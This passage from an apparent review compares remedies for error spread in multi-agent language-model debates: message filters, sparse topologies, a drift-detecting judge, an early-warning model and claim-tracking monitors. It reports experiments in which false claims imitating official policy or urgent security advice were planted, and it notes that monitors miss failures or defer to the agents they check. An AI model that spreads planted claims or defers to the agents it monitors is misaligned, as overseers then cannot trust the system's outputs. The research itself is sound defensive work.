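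MetaGPT, introduced in 2023, is an early multi-agent framework that uses fixed document formats. Xie and colleagues describe it as organizing agents around standard operating procedures borrowed from human workplaces. When they inserted a plainly worded false claim, it reached the final output in 46.7% of MetaGPT's runs on multi-step logic and calculation problems, and in 5.0% and 11.7% of runs on two other kinds of task. Rates in the other five frameworks they tested were generally low. The document formats did not prevent the error from spreading, but they may not be the reason for MetaGPT's high rate, because the frameworks differ in many other ways.

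Formats also cannot supply knowledge that the writer lacks, and in Liu's relays a ledger did no better than an ordinary note.

### Hiding messages that seem wrong

Another approach is to remove mistaken messages before other agents read them. In *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two filters that run between rounds. In the first, the model rates each answer from the previous round as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and the software hides those rated incorrect. The second keeps only the answer with the lowest perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the model. This relies on the assumption that a model is more often wrong when it is less confident.

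Tian and colleagues support the idea with a mathematical model. It assumes that an agent that has read the previous round answers correctly with probability

*e*^(−α*N*),

where *N* is the number of wrong messages and α measures how easily they mislead the agent. With α = 0.3, for example, an agent that reads two wrong messages is right 55% of the time. Hiding one of them raises this to 74%, and hiding both raises it to 100%.

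The assumption therefore guarantees that hiding wrong messages helps, and it leaves out the right ones. If the software hid the whole transcript, *N* would be zero and the formula would make every agent certain to answer correctly. Yet in the same mathematical model, an agent that answers without any messages can be wrong. The theory therefore cannot be used to compare the benefit of hiding wrong messages with the harm of hiding right ones.

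In the main experiments, three agents debated for two rounds. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | Ordinary debate | Self-rating filter | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.6 | 56.8 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 71.2 | 71.2 | 80.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 38.6 | 37.0 | 39.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.2 | 79.6 | 75.0 |

These are averages over five runs of 100 questions, and scores typically varied by two to five points between runs. Only the 9-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is large by comparison. But a vote among six independent answers from that model scored 82.0% and used fewer tokens than the filtered debate. The filter seems mainly to have undone harm that the debate had caused.

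The perplexity filter may also have helped by shortening the prompt, since it passes on only one answer. Tian and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did worse with more agents because its outputs became too long. Hiding the same number of messages at random would show how much the choice of message matters.

The results also depended on how the self-rating filter treated uncertain answers. Hiding these as well as the answers rated incorrect raised the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 71.2% to 81.4%, but lowered it for Qwen2.5-7B from 56.8% to 54.8%, so a designer would have to test this setting for each model. The self-rating filter used 13% to 66% more tokens than an ordinary debate, while the perplexity filter usually saved about 30%.

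### Fixed limits on who reads whom

A sparse topology limits which messages each agent sees, regardless of their content. In Sparse MAD, agents read messages only from the peers they are connected to. Tian and colleagues compared this method with their filters in groups of six agents. Each agent in the sparse groups read messages from two others, which takes 12 connections instead of the 30 in a fully connected group.

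With Qwen2.5-7B, the three methods gave similar results. On MATH, Sparse MAD scored 59.2%, self-rating 60.8% and perplexity 58.8%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Sparse MAD scored far higher than the filters on MATH (76.4% against 62.8% and 63.8%) but far lower on MMLU-Pro (38.6% against 66.2% and 67.4%). Those MMLU-Pro scores for the filters are about 30 points higher than with three agents, and Tian and colleagues do not explain why. Their comparison also lacks an unfiltered, fully connected group of six agents, so it does not show whether the sparse layout improved accuracy.

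The spreading model of Xie and colleagues suggests that errors spread more slowly when each agent reads fewer of the others. If six agents form a ring and each reads both neighbors, the spectral radius of the communication graph is 2, compared with 5 when every agent reads all the others. Reading fewer agents also slows the spread of a correct answer that only one agent has found.

### When the hidden message is right

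The harm from hiding messages depends on what share of all messages are right. Suppose a filter hides 60% of wrong messages and 20% of right ones. If three quarters of the messages are right, it hides 15 wrong and 15 right messages out of every 100.

Pitre and colleagues' debates suggest how much a group could lose if agents never read each other's answers. The table compares, in percent, how often the first majority was right with how often the group's final answer was right.

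| Question set | First majority | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 36.8 | 47.7 |
| HotpotQA (several documents) | 41.3 | 61.3 |
| MuSiQue (several documents) | 21.1 | 35.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.3 | 66.0 |
| Ethics | 70.5 | 61.5 |

Stopping after the first answers would have lowered scores by 11 to 20 points on four of these five sets. On the sixth set, MedQA, many first answers may have been missing or unreadable. The same problem could inflate some of the gains on the four sets, and a moderator settled the debates that ended in disagreement, so discussion may not account for all of the improvement. Hiding the messages would have helped on Ethics, where groups often abandoned a right answer during discussion.

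Removing correct messages also hurt performance in Gong and colleagues' two-agent test. A filter that can't distinguish correct messages from wrong ones raises Resistance only by lowering Receptivity.

### A judge that compares successive answers

A monitor can leave the agents' messages unchanged until it detects a possible problem. Becker and colleagues built one called DRIFTJudge, which uses the same language model as the agents. After each turn, it receives the question and the group's previous and new solutions, and decides which solution is better. If it picks the previous one, it reports drift.

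The software can then either regenerate the turn or call DRIFTPolicy, a fourth agent that gives the others feedback. DRIFTPolicy's prompt states that the discussion is going badly and lists the kinds of error that the human experts had found, such as repetition and excessive criticism.

On MMLU-Pro, DRIFTJudge detected 57% of the turns that drifted (its recall), but only 15% of its warnings were right (its precision). It gave no warning on 92% of the turns that did not drift. These figures imply that about 24 in every 1,000 turns drifted, of which the judge would catch 14 and miss 10, while raising 78 false alarms. Its overall accuracy was 91%, lower than the roughly 98% that a monitor would achieve by never giving a warning.

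Becker and colleagues report that DRIFTPolicy mitigates about 31% of drift cases. In that test, they decided when to intervene by using the reference answers, which a real system doesn't have, instead of DRIFTJudge. Their published counts show a smaller effect. Of 373 debates, an average of 49.0 drifted without intervention, 39.7 with DRIFTPolicy (19% fewer) and 35.7 with regeneration (27% fewer). Regenerating a turn known to have gone wrong therefore worked at least as well as DRIFTPolicy's tailored feedback.

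When DRIFTJudge chose when to intervene, the benefits were inconsistent. The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Pro after seven turns, in percent.

| Model and decision rule | No monitor | Judge and feedback | Judge and regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, voting | 55.7 | 60.1 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, consensus | 57.5 | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, voting | 39.2 | 39.4 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, consensus | 41.2 | 39.5 | 35.7 |

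Feedback clearly raised final accuracy only for Llama with voting. The gain was 4.5 points, about 3 of which were already present after the first turn. Becker and colleagues emphasize that, for Qwen with voting, feedback reduced the drop in accuracy between the first and last turns from 3.66 points to 0.08. But the accuracies they report give a drop of 0.8 points with feedback, and the group with feedback started 2.7 points lower, so the final scores are almost the same.

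The monitor added little running time. Judging and feedback increased the average by 8.5%, and judging with regeneration increased it by 17%. False alarms could be a bigger drawback, because each one prompts a group to change an answer that had not become worse.

### Warnings based on answers alone

Pitre and colleagues tried to predict errors one round before they began. Their early-warning model is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It uses 40 measurements, including how many different answers the agents have given, how often they have changed their answers and how much confidence they report. The model does not use the text of the messages or the question.

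They trained and tested it on 304 debates, including one that ended correctly and one that ended incorrectly for each question. A language model labeled when each error began, without seeing the reference answer. The table gives the results in percent. Its last column shows how often a system that never warned would have been right.

| Error | Precision | Recall | Correct predictions | If it never warned |
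|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature consensus | 60 | 69 | 66 | 56 |
| Failure to resolve a disagreement | 52 | 70 | 58 | 55 |
| Failure to recover after a missing answer | 88 | 74 | 89 | 69 |

The model predicted premature consensus better than GPT-4.1-mini, which read the messages and had 46% precision and 46% recall. The model did best on missing answers, but these are easy to spot. A rule that warned whenever an agent gave no answer had 74% precision and 92% recall, about as good overall as the model.

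Even when a warning is correct, the group may not be about to fail. All three errors were nearly as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that ended incorrectly, so even perfectly accurate warnings of premature consensus would interrupt successful groups almost as often as unsuccessful ones. In Pitre and colleagues' larger comparison, premature consensus was much more common in failures, but that comparison did not pair debates by question and used different labeling prompts for failures and successes.

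The labels are also uncertain. Two separate labeling runs agreed in 81% of debates on whether premature consensus had occurred. The figures measure how accurately errors were predicted, and Pitre and colleagues did not test whether acting on the warnings improves the groups' answers.

### Tracking claims from message to message

Xie and colleagues built a monitor that intercepts every message before other agents receive it. A language model splits the message into short claims, and a smaller model compares each one with claims that the system has already confirmed. Claims that follow from the confirmed ones pass. If a claim contradicts them, the monitor returns the message to its author for correction, along with the conflicting evidence. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it removes the claim and lets the discussion continue.

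Many claims neither follow from the confirmed ones nor contradict them. The monitor has three modes for these. "Speed" labels them as unverified and passes them on. "Balanced" checks those from influential agents, such as an agent that summarizes for the others. "Strict" checks them all, using a knowledge base that the researchers built and a language model that weighs the evidence.

The researchers planted false claims in three frameworks, including MetaGPT. Some were plainly worded, while others imitated official policy or urgent security advice. The table shows how often the final output was free of the planted error, how often it was also usable, and the average cost of each usable output. For comparison, it includes results for agents that reviewed their own messages and for AGrail, a guardrail that accepts or rejects whole messages.

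| Method | Free of the error (%) | Also usable (%) | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32 | 32 | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail | 79 | 11 | 19,902 | 99 |
| Speed | 89 | 88 | 21,227 | 150 |
| Balanced | 93 | 91 | 30,844 | 180 |
| Strict | 94 | 93 | 57,610 | 218 |

AGrail kept most errors out, but few of its runs produced anything usable. Removing individual claims did much less damage to the work. Strict mode gave five percentage points more protection than Speed mode but used 2.7 times as many tokens. Protection was weaker than average in some cases, such as in LangGraph, where Speed kept out only 58% of the claims that imitated official policy.

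Detecting the planted error without blocking it barely helped. When the researchers turned off blocking, only 3.1% of outputs were free of the error, compared with 2.2% without any protection, and the runs used almost five times as many tokens as unprotected ones. Removing a flagged claim therefore seems to work better than issuing a warning that other agents may ignore, at least when the monitor is right.

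Blocking could make matters worse when a confirmed claim is wrong. Suppose a mistaken check leads the system to confirm a notice period of 30 days. If an agent later reads the contract and writes "60 days", the monitor would send the message back because it contradicts the confirmed claim. Xie and colleagues measured how well the system stops planted errors but did not report how often it blocks true claims. The high share of usable outputs suggests that wrongful blocking rarely ruined a run in these tests.

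### Whether the check uses the source

The remedies address different ways of losing the source, and most of their checks do not use a source document. The table describes the versions that the researchers tested.

| Remedy | Problem it mainly addresses | What the check uses |
|---|---|---|
| Structured messages | Facts missing from later agents' contexts | No check |
| Self-rating filter | Mistaken peers | The question |
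| Perplexity filter | Mistaken peers, long contexts | The model's confidence in the text |
| Sparse topology | Mistaken peers, long contexts | No check |
| DRIFTJudge | Answers that get worse, whatever the cause | The question and two solutions |
| Early-warning model | Errors in reaching agreement | Answers and stated confidence |
| Claim tracking | False claims that spread | Confirmed claims and a knowledge base |

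An exam question usually contains all the source material, so the self-rating filter and DRIFTJudge had access to it. In a discussion of a contract, they would also need the contract, and claim tracking would need it in the knowledge base. The early-warning model would treat three agents who agree on 60 days exactly like three who agree on 30.

A filter has to read more tokens per check if it is given the source. In the worked example, a filter that rated each message separately before the next round would make 18 checks over seven rounds. If each check included the 4,000-token contract and a 400-token message, the filter would read 79,200 tokens in total, nearly as many as the 84,000 tokens of contract text that the agents read.

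It also doesn't guarantee that the monitor detects the error. In Zhao and colleagues' study of coding agents, a monitor that had the task's requirements still missed most of the failures caused by ignoring them. A monitor could also defer to the agents it is checking, as Gong and colleagues' second agent did even though it had the evidence. To limit this, the monitor could answer the question from the contract before it sees the discussion. Software could then compare that answer with the group's and send any disagreement to a person, without letting the monitor revise its answer.
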